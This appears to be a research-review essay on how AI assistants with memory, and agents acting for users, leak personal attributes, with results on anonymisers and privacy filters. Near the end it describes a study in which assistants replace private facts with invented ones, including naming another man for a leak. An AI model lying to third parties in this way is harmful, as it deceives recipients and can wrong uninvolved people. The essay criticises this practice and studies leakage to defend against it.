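|---|---|---|
| All messages in the first session | 14.3% | 13.9% |
| Opening message of later sessions | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| Other messages in later sessions | 18.5% | 12.1% |

Memory is empty in the first session, and a user's opening message comes before the assistant has written anything. Users with memory on disclosed clearly more than users with it off, but only after the assistant had replied. In 38% of its replies, the assistant with memory mentioned information available only from an earlier session. The assistant without memory asked more open questions, but users gave it fewer exact values.

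Memory mainly led users to state attributes they had previously only hinted at. They gave the exact value of such an attribute in 1.5 of every 100 messages with memory on, and in 0.7 with it off. For attributes they had never hinted at, the rates were 0.6 and 0.5. When the assistant mentioned an attribute, users confirmed it 28% of the time, corrected it 5% of the time and let it pass 66% of the time. Letting it pass is normal, since few people interrupt a conversation about running to discuss an assumption about their working hours.

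If each confirmation makes the next mention more likely, the effect of stopping the mentions should grow over time. The researchers tested this by continuing the conversations for ten sessions after session 40 while another model edited the assistant's replies. For each user, it removed all mentions of one random group of attributes and left mentions of another group untouched.

For every 1,000 mentions the editor removed, it prevented about 5.1 first-time disclosures of an exact value in the user's next message. Over the ten sessions, it removed an average of 1.8 mentions per attribute. If each edit affected only the next message, 1,000 attributes should have produced about 1.8 × 5.1 ≈ 9 fewer disclosures. Disclosures actually fell from 58 to 37 per 1,000 attributes, a drop of 21, more than twice the prediction.

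The ratio of the actual drop to the predicted one grew from 1.6 over the first five sessions to 2.3 over all ten, which fits a loop through the stored summaries. Some of the excess over the prediction could still arise within a single session, because an edit may affect the user's third reply as well as the next one.

### When the stored value is wrong

If such an assistant mistook the hospital receptionist for a nurse, it might recommend a nursing course. The receptionist could correct it only by revealing their real job or by saying they aren't a nurse, which would still narrow the possibilities. If they ignored the mistake, it would stay in the assistant's record.

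In the simulations, the assistant carried a wrong value over from an earlier session in about 3% of its replies. Users corrected 31% of these errors. The summary recorded 45% of them as fact, and the model guessed the same wrong value again at the next test in 33% of cases. The summariser was instructed to record only what users said about themselves, but this instruction alone didn't keep the assistant's assumptions out.

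Users who were trying to keep their attributes private did worse. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers told users not to state or confirm any attribute, and had a judge reject any message that did. These users corrected only 3% of the values the model got wrong, and the model repeated 52% of the wrong values at the next test.

### Refusing is also a clue

A user could instead ask the assistant to drop the subject, but this may not protect them. If people with something to hide make this request more often than others do, the request is itself evidence, with its own likelihood ratio, that the user has something to hide.

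The researchers checked this for five attributes in conversations where users were trying not to state any of them. Before labelling the refusals, they chose which values of each attribute people might want to keep private. The last column is the first rate divided by the second.

| Private value | Refusals by users who had it | Refusals by other users | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | 21% | 7% | 3.0 |
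| Not a citizen | 24% | 5% | 4.8 |
| Has a disability | 18% | 6% | 3.0 |
| Unemployed | 15% | 6% | 2.5 |
| Income in the lowest two bands | 12% | 5% | 2.4 |

Take a listener who gives a 10% probability that a user is uninsured, or odds of 1 to 9. After a refusal:

posterior odds = 1/9 × 0.21/0.07 = 1/3

The belief rises to 25%. If the user doesn't refuse, the ratio is 0.79/0.93, and the belief falls slightly, to 8.6%. A second refusal is weaker evidence than the first, because someone who has already declined to discuss insurance will probably decline again whatever the reason.

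The likelihood ratio depends on how people in general behave, so one person can't change it. An insured user who declines on principle still looks more likely to be uninsured.

The models' guesses moved in the direction Bayes' rule predicts. After a refusal, the model was right about uninsured users' insurance more often (41% of the time, up from 27% without a refusal) and about insured users' less often (71%, down from 90%). Some of the added errors for insured users may be answers of "undetermined" rather than false labels, since both count as wrong.

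At a 10% prior, one refusal isn't enough to make "uninsured" the more likely answer. The models may have had other evidence in the record or given the refusals too much weight. Refusing to discuss a wrong value was also no better than ignoring it at getting the model to drop it. The model repeated 55% of the wrong values that users had refused to discuss and 53% of those they had ignored.

Claude chose when its characters refused, so a ratio of 3 describes how Claude plays an uninsured American. Real people may be more or less guarded. Refusals were rare when users had no instruction to protect their attributes, at about 1% of reactions to a mention.

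### Where to break the loop

The researchers compared remedies at three points, using Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash as assistants. At the user's end, they either rejected revealing messages or anonymised each message before the assistant saw it. In the memory, they anonymised each summary before storing it. At the assistant's end, they instructed the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask to confirm the user's attributes unless the user raised them. The assistant could still use what the user had asked for, tried or preferred in earlier sessions.

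Claude rated the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness in the current session and for coherence with what the user had said before.

| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence | Replies with a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Memory on | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 54% |
| Reject messages that state an attribute | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 | 44% |
| Also reject messages that hint at one | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 32% |
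| Anonymise user messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 35% |
| Anonymise stored summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39% |
| Instruct the assistant | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12% |

The instruction removed the extra leakage from memory while keeping all of the gain in helpfulness and about three-quarters of the gain in coherence. It is also the easiest remedy to adopt. The two rejection schemes are hardly practical because they discard whole messages, and the stricter one requires the user's true attributes.

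The coherence scores give the instruction an advantage over anonymisation, because a reply scores well if it carries forward what the user said earlier, and an anonymised record has less to carry forward. The helpfulness scores are a fairer comparison. Anonymising the summaries came within 0.3 points of the instruction on helpfulness and leaked slightly less, so anyone who cares mainly about leakage might prefer anonymisation.

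The instruction also doesn't protect what users volunteer. It brings leakage back to 53%, the same as for an assistant without memory, and a stronger model can infer more from the same records. Kimi K3 scored 62% on Qwen's records with memory, 58% with the instruction and 53% without memory. The drop from 62% to 58% could be due to chance.

The size of the leak also depends on the type of memory. In a repeat with Mistral Small 4 playing the users, an assistant that read every past summary leaked 11 points more than one without memory with Qwen, and 8 points more with DeepSeek. When the assistant retrieved only the five summaries most similar to the current message, the gaps shrank to 6 and 3 points. Revising individual facts in place didn't help; the gap was 10 points with both models. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for past context only when it seems relevant, so its gap may be closer to those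 for retrieval, but nobody has measured it.

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" control works at the same point as the instruction. It could weaken the loop for one subject, but the user first has to notice and select that subject, which reveals to the service that the subject matters to them.

### Simulated users and eight real ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from language models talking to each other. Claude's characters never get bored or suspicious, and they answer presuppositions truthfully because their instructions forbid them to contradict their profiles. The researchers also chose profiles to cover rare values, so the 58% leakage figure isn't an estimate for the American public. Repeating the experiment with Mistral's characters gave the same overall pattern, so the loop is less likely to be specific to Claude.

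To check the direction of the effect in people, the researchers ran a pilot with eight participants. Each participant talked with DeepSeek V4-Flash about their own life in 30 sessions and was told not to state any of eight attributes, including age, occupation and marital status. The researchers switched the assistant's memory on or off every five sessions. After each session, the model guessed the attributes from the whole record, and the participant marked the guesses.

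By the end, the model had correctly inferred between three and six of the eight attributes for each person. For every participant, more of the first correct guesses came in sessions with memory on than with it off, 31 against 7 in total. If memory made no difference, the chance of all eight participants showing this pattern would be 1 in 256. For seven of the eight participants, the model correctly inferred at least one attribute that they didn't remember stating.

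The ratio of 31 to 7 exaggerates how much memory adds in total. If memory brings out an attribute in session 6 that would have emerged anyway in session 12, this method credits it entirely to memory. The pilot is better evidence that memory makes attributes emerge sooner. The simulated users on the same schedule also had far more first correct guesses with memory on, although the final gap in the main experiment was only a few points.

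People reacted to the assistant's mentions much as the simulated users had. They let 80% of the mentions pass, and with memory on they confirmed 11% despite their instructions. Simulated users under the same restriction confirmed 2%, partly because the judge blocked most of their confirmations. The simulations may therefore understate how often people who are trying to be careful reveal something. The eight participants were paid volunteers who knew that the assistant's memory would vary, so their results can't establish how often this happens among ordinary users.

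### What providers do with remembered chats

A company can also use its chatbot's record of a person for purposes unrelated to the conversation. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear below replies on the Free and Go plans, and the system chooses them partly based on the current conversation. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memory and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Users can switch off personalisation, or only the use of past chats and memory. Either way, they may still see ads based on the current chat.

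OpenAI says it doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, or next to conversations about health, mental health or politics. It also says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. These rules restrict where ads appear, but OpenAI doesn't list which attributes its system may infer from past chats when choosing an ad. Garimella points out that a memory file already contains much of what an advertising profile needs, such as what someone is worried about or trying to buy.

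European users have different terms. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's EU privacy policy, updated in August, requires the user's consent for personalised ads, including the use of earlier chats. For generic ads, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent, and uses the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. According to the company's help page, personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

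On personal accounts, OpenAI may also train its models on chats and remembered information unless the user turns that setting off. It doesn't train on data from business, education or health-care workspaces by default. Even with memory off, OpenAI may still consult context from past chats in rare, high-risk situations.

Meta announced on October 1, 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI to personalise content and ads, according to EPIC (2025), an American privacy organisation. Fortune (2025) quotes a Meta privacy manager's example of someone who asks about a family holiday and then sees travel videos and hotel ads. The change also covers what people say to the assistant through Meta's smart glasses.

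OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never the chats or memories. Advertisers can still infer something about a person who clicks, because they write their own ads and can give OpenAI hints about when to show them. If an ad for compression socks appears mostly in chats about twelve-hour shifts, a person who follows it to the shop's website is more likely than other visitors to work such shifts.

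## What others learn when an assistant speaks for the user

Hotels, colleagues and other companies' assistants can learn more about a user than advertisers learn from clicks, because the user's assistant writes to them directly. They see only what the assistant sends, but it may draw on months of remembered conversations with the user.

Suppose the nurse from the evening chat asks an assistant to book a hotel for a weekend course. The nurse would probably have written one line with the dates. The assistant remembers the night shifts, so in its email to the hotel it also asks for blackout curtains, a room away from the lift and a late breakfast. The hotel might guess that the guest works nights or, wrongly, that the guest has insomnia. In the earlier examples the speaker chose what to send, but here the assistant does, and the nurse may never read the email.

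### Guessing from a single reply

Huang and colleagues tested how much such a reply reveals. They combined ten invented users, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine requests, such as arranging a flight or a company dinner. The attributes were six health conditions, two religions, financial distress and low income. After they removed implausible combinations, such as pregnancy for male users, 950 instances remained.

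In each instance, the assistant's memory held 27 ordinary notes about the user and three records that pointed to the attribute. The assistant answered the request, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, played the recipient. Luna read only the reply and could make up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes, with no list to choose from. To correct for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted Luna's success rate when the assistant's memory lacked the three records.

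In one example, a coordinator invites Paula Phillips, an invented user with type 1 diabetes, to a conference in Chicago and asks about special requests for the hotel. The assistant, GPT-6.1 Sol, mentions a meeting that clashes with checkout, a vegetarian diet and a refrigerator for insulin. It never uses the word "diabetes", but that is the recipient's first guess. When the assistant doesn't have the diabetes records, the recipient guesses only a vegetarian diet from its five replies, so the leak came from the records.

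Paula may well want a refrigerator, but asking whether the room has one would have served her just as well as telling the coordinator what she will keep in it. In other replies, assistants asked for low-sodium meals for users with high blood pressure, or explained that a user had to be back before sundown on Friday. Many of these details were helpful, but the task didn't require them.

The researchers ran the test with and without an instruction not to overshare sensitive information. In the table, "named" means the reply contained a word for the attribute, and "identified" means the recipient guessed it within three tries, after the correction for luck.

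| Assistant | Named, no instruction | Identified, no instruction | Named, with instruction | Identified, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the instruction, three of the models named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, yet the recipient identified it in 16.2% to 25.2%. Most of these identifications came on the first guess, which was correct in 13.0% to 21.0% of cases. The instruction reduced the share of replies that met all the task's requirements by at most 2.3 percentage points.

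The "identified" columns also include replies that named the attribute outright, and such replies probably account for most of Muse Spark's 61% without the instruction. For the three models that hardly ever named the attribute, almost all of the leakage came through inference.

Longer reasoning also did more to stop GPT-6.1 Sol from naming the attribute than from hinting at it. Without the privacy instruction, it named the attribute in 18.1% of cases at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.9% at the highest. The share of cases in which the recipient's first guess was right fell less, from 42.2% to 35.4%.

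Taking the name of the condition out of the memory didn't help either. With the privacy instruction, the recipient's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases when the records left out the name and 21.0% when they could include it. Notes that only name the condition, such as "the user has type 1 diabetes", led to a correct first guess in 14.0% of cases. Such a note gives the assistant less to act on than a tax record that lists insulin and glucose monitoring.

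### Five replies and three guesses

The chance that any one email leaks is lower than these percentages. For each case, the assistant wrote five replies, whereas a real assistant sends only one, and the case counted as a leak if the recipient guessed correctly from any of the five.

How much the rule raises the figures depends on whether the same cases leak every time. If every reply had the same independent chance of leaking, a chance of 5.6% would be enough to produce GPT-6.1 Sol's result:

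1 − (1 − 0.056)⁵ ≈ 0.25

If instead a quarter of the cases always leaked and the rest never did, a single reply would leak 25% of the time. Ignoring the correction for luck, the rate for one reply is therefore between about 6% and 25%. An assistant that sends dozens of messages for someone has many more chances to leak.

The researchers also instructed the recipient to look for private attributes, but a coordinator with forty bookings to make might not wonder about the refrigerator.

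Even a correct guess may be far from certain. Suppose that one guest in 200 has type 1 diabetes, and that these guests are ten times as likely as others to ask for a refrigerator and ten times as likely to ask for a low-sugar breakfast. If the two requests are independent clues, together they raise the odds of diabetes from 1:199 to about 1:2, so diabetes could be the recipient's best guess with a probability of only 33%.

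InferPriv doesn't measure how often such guesses would be wrong about other people. The users in its control test have nothing in their memories to suggest any of the sensitive attributes, so they don't represent, say, a parent who needs a refrigerator for baby milk. This kind of mistake is much less likely when a request mentions insulin.

### Longer exchanges

InferPriv stops after one reply, but renting a flat or applying for a loan usually takes several. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) compares one-turn and six-turn conversations between two assistants. It pairs each of ten invented users with the nine others on 49 tasks, which gives 4,410 pairings. One assistant opens the conversation on its user's behalf, and the other replies in a role such as landlord or psychiatrist. Each has access only to its own user's personal facts, about 147 on average.

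GPT-5 used contextual integrity to label which facts were appropriate to share in each task. The leakage rate is the share of facts labelled inappropriate that the user's assistant stated anywhere in the conversation. The table shows the rate after six turns divided by the rate after one turn.

| Assistant | No extra instruction | Told to protect privacy | Told to complete the task above all |
|---|---|---|---|
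| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 3.14 | 1.48 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.37 |

The study's headline finding, that leakage rises up to threefold, comes from one small model that was given no privacy instruction. Qwen3-8B leaked no more in six turns than in one. According to the paper's text, Llama's leakage stayed nearly flat and both Qwen models leaked more in longer conversations, but the paper's table doesn't support this. The percentages in the table are also ten times the rates in the text, so the ratios between rates are more reliable than the rates themselves.

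The rates in the text are fairly low. Qwen3-4B-Thinking stated about 1.6% of the user's facts that were inappropriate for the task in a one-turn conversation, and 4.9% in a six-turn one.

The models that leaked less information often completed less of the task. In six-turn conversations, Llama 3.1 8B stated about 1% of the facts it should have withheld, but shared only about a quarter of the facts the task needed. *Capable but Careless* (2026) found a similar pattern among 15 computer-use agents, which operate software on a user's behalf. GPT-5.4 leaked comparatively little, mainly because it often refused the task. On average, the agents leaked information in 68% of everyday requests, so the near-zero rates of direct disclosure in InferPriv are not typical of assistants.

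In the six-turn conversations, leakage peaked in the first or second turn for almost every model. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) also found that leaks usually began early, in 20-turn exchanges within systems of cooperating AI agents. They recorded when each run first disclosed a protected value, such as an account number or a diagnosis. Of 339 first disclosures, 62% came in the second or third turn and 19% in the last ten.

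That timing may partly reflect the script. Agents disclosed the protected value in 26% of turns that asked them to confirm something, but in less than 3% of turns of any other kind. If the script had put more of those requests near the end, more leaks might have come late.

The recipient can also pass information on. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same tasks with two to ten agents. The share of tasks with any leak stayed between 61% and 63%, so adding agents mostly changed who learned the protected value. With seven agents in a hierarchy, the value reached an agent outside the original pair in about half of the tasks. For a user, this could mean that a fact meant for the travel agency also reaches the airline and the hotel.

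### Facts stated and facts deduced

The judge in *Loose Lips* ignored implications, and the main results count a fact only if the assistant stated every part of it. The threefold rise therefore means that the assistant stated more facts, not that a recipient could deduce more from the same facts.

Suppose the nurse's assistant tells a landlord that its user sleeps during the day, washes uniforms at home and wants to live near the hospital. If all three facts are appropriate to share, *Loose Lips* would record no leakage, even though the landlord can probably guess the user's job. The count of leaked facts can also overstate what the landlord learns. If an assistant states a diagnosis and then four details of the treatment, the count rises by five, although the landlord knew about the illness after the first fact.

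Neither InferPriv nor *Loose Lips* measures how well a recipient can infer an attribute after each message. Researchers could measure this by running InferPriv's guesser on the *Loose Lips* conversations after every turn.

Combining harmless-looking messages can reveal a fact that none of them contains. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants a company's private documents and research tasks that also required web searches. A second model received only the searches. In one example, the assistant searches twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a shop called Lee's Market, then looks for something else connected with the figure 15%. From these searches, the second model can infer that the shop's traffic grew by 15%.

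The full set contains 1,001 tasks. When the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct did the research, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34% of test tasks. Training the model only to do the research better raised this to 52%, at least partly because it then searched more. These figures don't show whether the observer combined clues from several searches or learned the fact from a single one. Before the extra training, 43% of the model's searches named the company and 17% contained a percentage, so some searches probably revealed a good deal on their own.

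*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests what a questioner can infer only by combining answers from several agents. Its scenarios divide the clues among the agents so that none of them can observe the sensitive attribute. The researchers gave the questioner a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask them. The results therefore approximate the most a well-prepared questioner could learn, which may be far more than an ordinary recipient would work out.

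Ogundoyin and Ikram found no such deductions. They checked 2,954 texts that didn't state the protected value, and nobody could recover it from any of them. Pooling what two agents had seen didn't help in any of 172,949 pairs either. A language model had flagged 503 of those pairs as successes, but manual checks rejected every one.

The results may differ because the studies involved different kinds of secrets. Many of Ogundoyin and Ikram's protected values were exact names, numbers or amounts, and a request for a low-sodium breakfast doesn't reveal an account number. InferPriv uses broad attributes that come with familiar needs and habits. Ogundoyin and Ikram's corpus did include diagnoses, though, so this is probably not the whole explanation. An assistant arranging a hotel stay also has more reason to mention a user's needs than an agent filling in a financial record.

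### Traces in the partner's turns

A speaker's attributes can also show up in what the other party writes. In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026) generated 4,375 conversations between characters, mostly from films, then repeated them, changing only whether the partner could read the speaker's biography. A separate model read each conversation and chose the speaker's biography from three options.

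In one pair of conversations, the speaker is Sam, an architect from *Sleepless in Seattle*. A partner who has read Sam's biography starts talking about remodelling houses and the shortage of trained architects.

The partner used at least one uncommon word from the speaker's biography in 3.09% of all conversations, up from 2.17%. The reader's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 84.3%, compared with 33% for random choices. When the researchers hid the partner's turns from the reader, accuracy rose by only 1.9 percentage points, so most of the gain came from those turns.

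Copied words can't explain much of this, because they appeared in so few conversations. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 83.9% even in conversations where the partner had used no uncommon words from the biography. The partner was presumably steering towards the speaker's interests or paraphrasing.

The evidence is narrow, since both characters ran on the same 8-billion-parameter model and the increase in copied words appeared with only one of four training methods. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about chat logs that omit one side of a conversation. Removing the nurse's messages, for example, would leave the assistant's advice about resting after a night shift, which could hint at the nurse's job.

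### Guessing a job from encrypted traffic

An observer such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network may learn which assistants a person uses without being able to read the messages. Encryption hides the text but not the size and timing of the data packets, which differ between, say, an assistant that draws diagrams and one that searches medical papers.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded automated sessions with 50 popular specialised versions of ChatGPT. Their program correctly identified the version in use about 87% of the time. They chose requests that triggered each assistant's special functions and discarded short text-only exchanges, so the assistants would probably be harder to recognise in everyday use.

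A second program inferred which of 12 broad occupational categories a person belonged to from a ranked list of the assistants they used. To simulate users, the researchers had language models generate a working day in each job and pick the five most useful assistants. They also asked 49 real people with experience of such tools which ones they would use at work. They didn't record these people's traffic, but they added identification errors at the rate found in the first test. The last column, calculated from the published group sizes, gives the accuracy of always guessing the three largest categories.

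| Group | Users | First guess right | Right within three guesses | Naming the three largest categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, jobs where language models can help most | 3,306 | 41.2% | 73.9% | 52% |
| Real people | 49 | 46.3% | 69.1% | 67% |

For all 5,538 simulated users, including those in jobs where language models can help less, accuracy within three guesses fell to 58.9%.

The result for real people is less impressive because 33 of the 49 were managers, technologists, or clerical and service workers. Someone who knew this could do almost as well as the program by naming those three categories for everyone. But the program didn't have that information, and its first guess was right far more often than the 27% achieved by calling everyone a manager.

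Accuracy varied widely between categories. The program's first guess was right about 90% of the time for the six medical workers in the real group and 83% of the time for simulated ones. For machine operators it was never right in either group, probably because few of the assistants were useful for their work.

Accuracy also rose with the number of assistants the observer could identify, much as guesses about a speaker improve with each message. The observer would learn little about a nurse who uses one general-purpose chatbot for everything. But if the nurse used separate assistants for drug interactions, medical papers and shift planning, the observer could infer a job in health care without reading any of the messages.

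## Protections when the loss is spread over many messages

Most privacy filters judge each message separately and pass it if it reveals little on its own, which leaves the small amounts free to add up. Suppose a filter blocks any message that a nurse is more than twice as likely to send as someone else, and a nurse sends a run of messages that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. All of them pass. If the messages are independent and the listener starts at 2%, the odds after n messages are:

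odds = 1.5ⁿ / 49

The belief passes 50% at the tenth message, 95% at the 17th and 99.9% at the 27th. Each message adds the same amount to the log-odds, which have no maximum, so a long enough conversation brings the belief arbitrarily close to certainty. A stricter filter only delays this: with a limit of 1.1, messages that just stay within it bring the belief to 95% by the 72nd message.

Blocking a message can reveal the speaker's occupation if the listener sees the gap. In the original nurse table, a limit of 2 hides every message about shift work or health, which make up 40% of a nurse's messages and 15% of other people's. A gap therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. A nurse's messages, visible or hidden, provide an average of 0.183 nats of evidence each, compared with 0.185 without the filter. The listener can no longer tell which of the two topics came up, but learns that the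 speaker is a nurse almost as fast.

A filter could instead keep a running total across messages. Suppose a listener starts out 2% sure of an attribute and the filter must keep that below 20%. It would let the likelihood ratios multiply to about 12 and block any message that would take the product higher. Six of the messages above would pass, but not the seventh. This limits the loss, but the filter needs a separate total for each attribute and a good estimate of every ratio. It also has to guess what the listener already believes, because the same limit would let a listener who starts at 30% reach 84%. And if the total resets with each new conversation, the loss can still build up across conversations.

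### Removing names and identifiers

Redaction tools mask names and other identifiers but leave clues that depend on context. In an example from *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024), someone writes that they walked over to see "this left shark thing" live after their final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark became famous at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, so an informed reader can tell where the writer lived.

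Microsoft's Azure redaction tool reduced GPT-4's accuracy at guessing eight personal attributes from 87% to 66% on 426 real Reddit profiles. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, found almost no benefit from the same company's tool when a newer model, GLM-5, guessed attributes from 723 synthetic comments, with accuracy falling from 62% to 61%. The change of model may not fully explain the smaller drop, because the texts also differed.

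Masking also makes text less usable. Staab and colleagues asked 50 participants whether they would use the anonymised version of a text in an online conversation. Participants said yes to 37% of the versions masked by Azure and 93% of those rewritten by a language model.

### Rewriting until a model can no longer guess

The rewriting method, which Staab and colleagues call adversarial anonymisation, sets two language models against each other:

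1. One model reads the text, guesses the author's attributes and explains its reasoning.
2. The other edits the passages behind those guesses, deleting details or making them vaguer.
3. The first model tries again on the new text. The loop ends when it has nothing left to guess from, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Checking what a model can still infer from the edited text is a stricter test than counting removed phrases. Suppose someone writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now. Deleting either half removes about half of the revealing words, but a model can still infer the writer's age from the other half.

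When GPT-4 did both the editing and the guessing, accuracy on the Reddit profiles fell to 45% after three rounds of editing and 42% after five. Without feedback from the guessing model, accuracy after five rounds was about 10 percentage points higher. Precise facts were the easiest to hide. After three rounds, the guessing model named the right city 1% of the time, compared with 25% after Azure's redaction, but it still named the right country 46% of the time.

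Some of the remaining 42% reflects statistical guessing rather than leakage. If someone writes about lipstick and the editor removes every statement of their sex, a guesser will still say "female" and usually be right. Staab and colleagues leave open whether such a text counts as anonymous. They found that after the rewriting, the guesser relied less on direct evidence and more on statistical guesses of this kind.

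Rewriting with GPT-4 cost less than 3.5 cents per comment per round, but it required sending the private text to an outside company, which many users want to avoid. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh therefore trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite the text on the user's own machine. The table compares it with other methods on two sets of comments. In the harder set, the personal information lies in the context. "Meaning kept" is GLM-5's rating, from 0 to 1, of how much of the original meaning survived.

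| Method | Attributes guessed | Meaning kept | Guessed, harder set | Meaning kept, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62% | 1.00 | 78% | 1.00 |
| Azure redaction | 61% | 0.94 | 73% | 0.90 |
| Rewriting with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.76 | 45% | 0.68 |
| GRASP, best overall balance | 26% | 0.61 | 38% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 20% | 0.42 | 33% | 0.36 |

The most private setting loses more than half of the meaning. Its overall usefulness score in the paper is still 0.68 because that average includes a readability score of 0.98, but fluent text is little help if the user's question is lost. None of the methods made income much harder to guess, either. GLM-5 guessed it correctly for 56% of the original comments and 54% of the most private versions, perhaps because most people fall into a common income band.

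In a failed version of their method, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded the model only for making its practice opponent guess wrong, and the model disguised the clues instead of removing them. This worked against the practice opponent, but the stronger GLM-5 recovered more of the attributes on the harder set. They fixed this by penalising the model whenever the opponent guessed confidently, whether the guess was right or wrong. Text anonymised today still has this problem, since someone may run a better model on it in five years.

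*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adds a defence that alters the text so that a language model refuses to profile its author. A human reader could presumably still profile the author.

The GRASP test used single comments, so it doesn't measure how much a reader could learn from a hundred rewritten ones. If rewriting removed two-thirds of the evidence in each of the nurse's messages, the listener would need about 111 messages instead of 37 to reach 95%. That would help someone who writes occasionally, but it may delay the inference by only a few weeks for someone who chats every day. In the memory experiment of *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, rewriting every user message this way lowered leakage almost as much as the strictest filter did, but it also removed nearly all of the coherence that memory had added. The instruction not to presuppose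 attributes kept most of that coherence.

### Keeping count across a conversation

Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, describes a filter with a running total. It sits between the user and an outside language model, and keeps a list of the types of personal detail that have come up so far. Each type has a weight, such as 0.6 for a name, 0.5 for a location and 0.3 for an employer. The weights count for more in combination:

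score = Σ weight × (1 + 0.3 × number of other types seen)

CAMP gives a name alone a score of 0.6. Adding a location raises the score to (0.6 + 0.5) × 1.3 = 1.43, and adding an employer raises it to 1.4 × 1.6 = 2.24. Once the score reaches a threshold, 2.0 in the main test, CAMP replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones, using the same substitute for a detail each time. From then on, the outside model receives only the invented version. When it replies, CAMP puts the real names back before the user reads the answer. CAMP blocks card numbers and social security numbers whatever the score.

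Panjwani tried this on four invented conversations of seven to ten messages. The outside model received three to six types of personal detail under a standard filter that checks each message separately, and reportedly none under CAMP.

That zero overstates the protection, because CAMP forwards messages unchanged until the score reaches the threshold, which happened between the second and fifth turns. Rewriting the history afterwards can't remove the earlier versions from the provider's logs. The comparison with the standard filter is also odd, because both use Presidio to find personal details, and CAMP only adds a few extra patterns. A standard filter set to mask everything Presidio detects would have caught many of the same details without keeping a running total.

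Invented details can also make the answer wrong. If CAMP replaces a salary with another plausible figure, the model will plan a budget around the wrong income, and restoring the name doesn't correct the calculations. Panjwani reports that the replies stayed coherent, but a coherent reply can still contain this error.

The score also doesn't measure what a listener can infer, because it counts types of detail. Mentioning a second illness doesn't raise it. The nurse's four messages about cold food, insoles, iodine and worried relatives would probably score zero, because none contains a detail on CAMP's list. Panjwani acknowledges that the score misses anything the user only implies, and suggests adding a local model to detect such clues. That would bring the score closer to the running total of likelihood ratios, but the ratios would be just as hard to estimate.

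### Leaving out, blurring or replacing a detail

An assistant that writes on a user's behalf can choose what to say in the first place. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who wants time off for a second-round job interview and asks an assistant to write to their manager. The assistant could give no reason, give a vague one, or say that the user is attending a training session. They compared these approaches in 792 scenarios with seven language models. Another model played the recipient, asked two follow-up questions that were not meant to expose a lie, and then guessed the private facts from the whole exchange.

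In the table, a leakage score of 1 means every fact was guessed exactly, and a guess in the right general category counts as half. The leakage and usefulness figures are averages of the published results for the seven models.

| Approach | Leakage after follow-up | Rise in exact guesses due to follow-up | Usefulness (0–1) | Seems open and natural (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 6.2 points | 0.95 | 4.40 |
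| Leave it out | 0.16 | 8.3 points | 0.82 | 3.64 |
| Make it vaguer | 0.24 | 11.8 points | 0.81 | 3.41 |
| Replace it | 0.22 | 3.9 points | 0.94 | 4.35 |

Vague answers did badly because they narrowed the possibilities and made it obvious that the writer was holding something back. When the recipient asked again, the assistants tended to give answers closer to the truth. False answers worked better because they gave the recipient no reason to ask again.

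Xiao and colleagues conclude that replacement offers the best balance, and it does score highest on their combined measure of privacy and usefulness. But leaving the detail out leaked less for all seven models, even after the follow-up questions, so it better suits a user who cares more about secrecy than about a smooth reply. The choice of approach mattered much less than the situation, which accounted for 98% of the variation in the combined score. For example, if someone needs a schedule that fits around chemotherapy, the request itself reveals the illness however the assistant words it.

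One objection to replacement is that it's lying. Xiao and colleagues call it "disclosure management", and argue that a manager needs to know when the user is away, not why. One of their comparisons is telling a manager about "a personal appointment" instead of therapy, but that statement is vague and true, so it doesn't defend replacing the truth with something false. They limit replacement to facts about the user, and exclude medical, legal and safety matters where the recipient needs the truth. Yet their own worked example goes well beyond facts about the user. When a user's partner asks about a colleague who leaked confidential files, the assistant names another man and invents a different incident.

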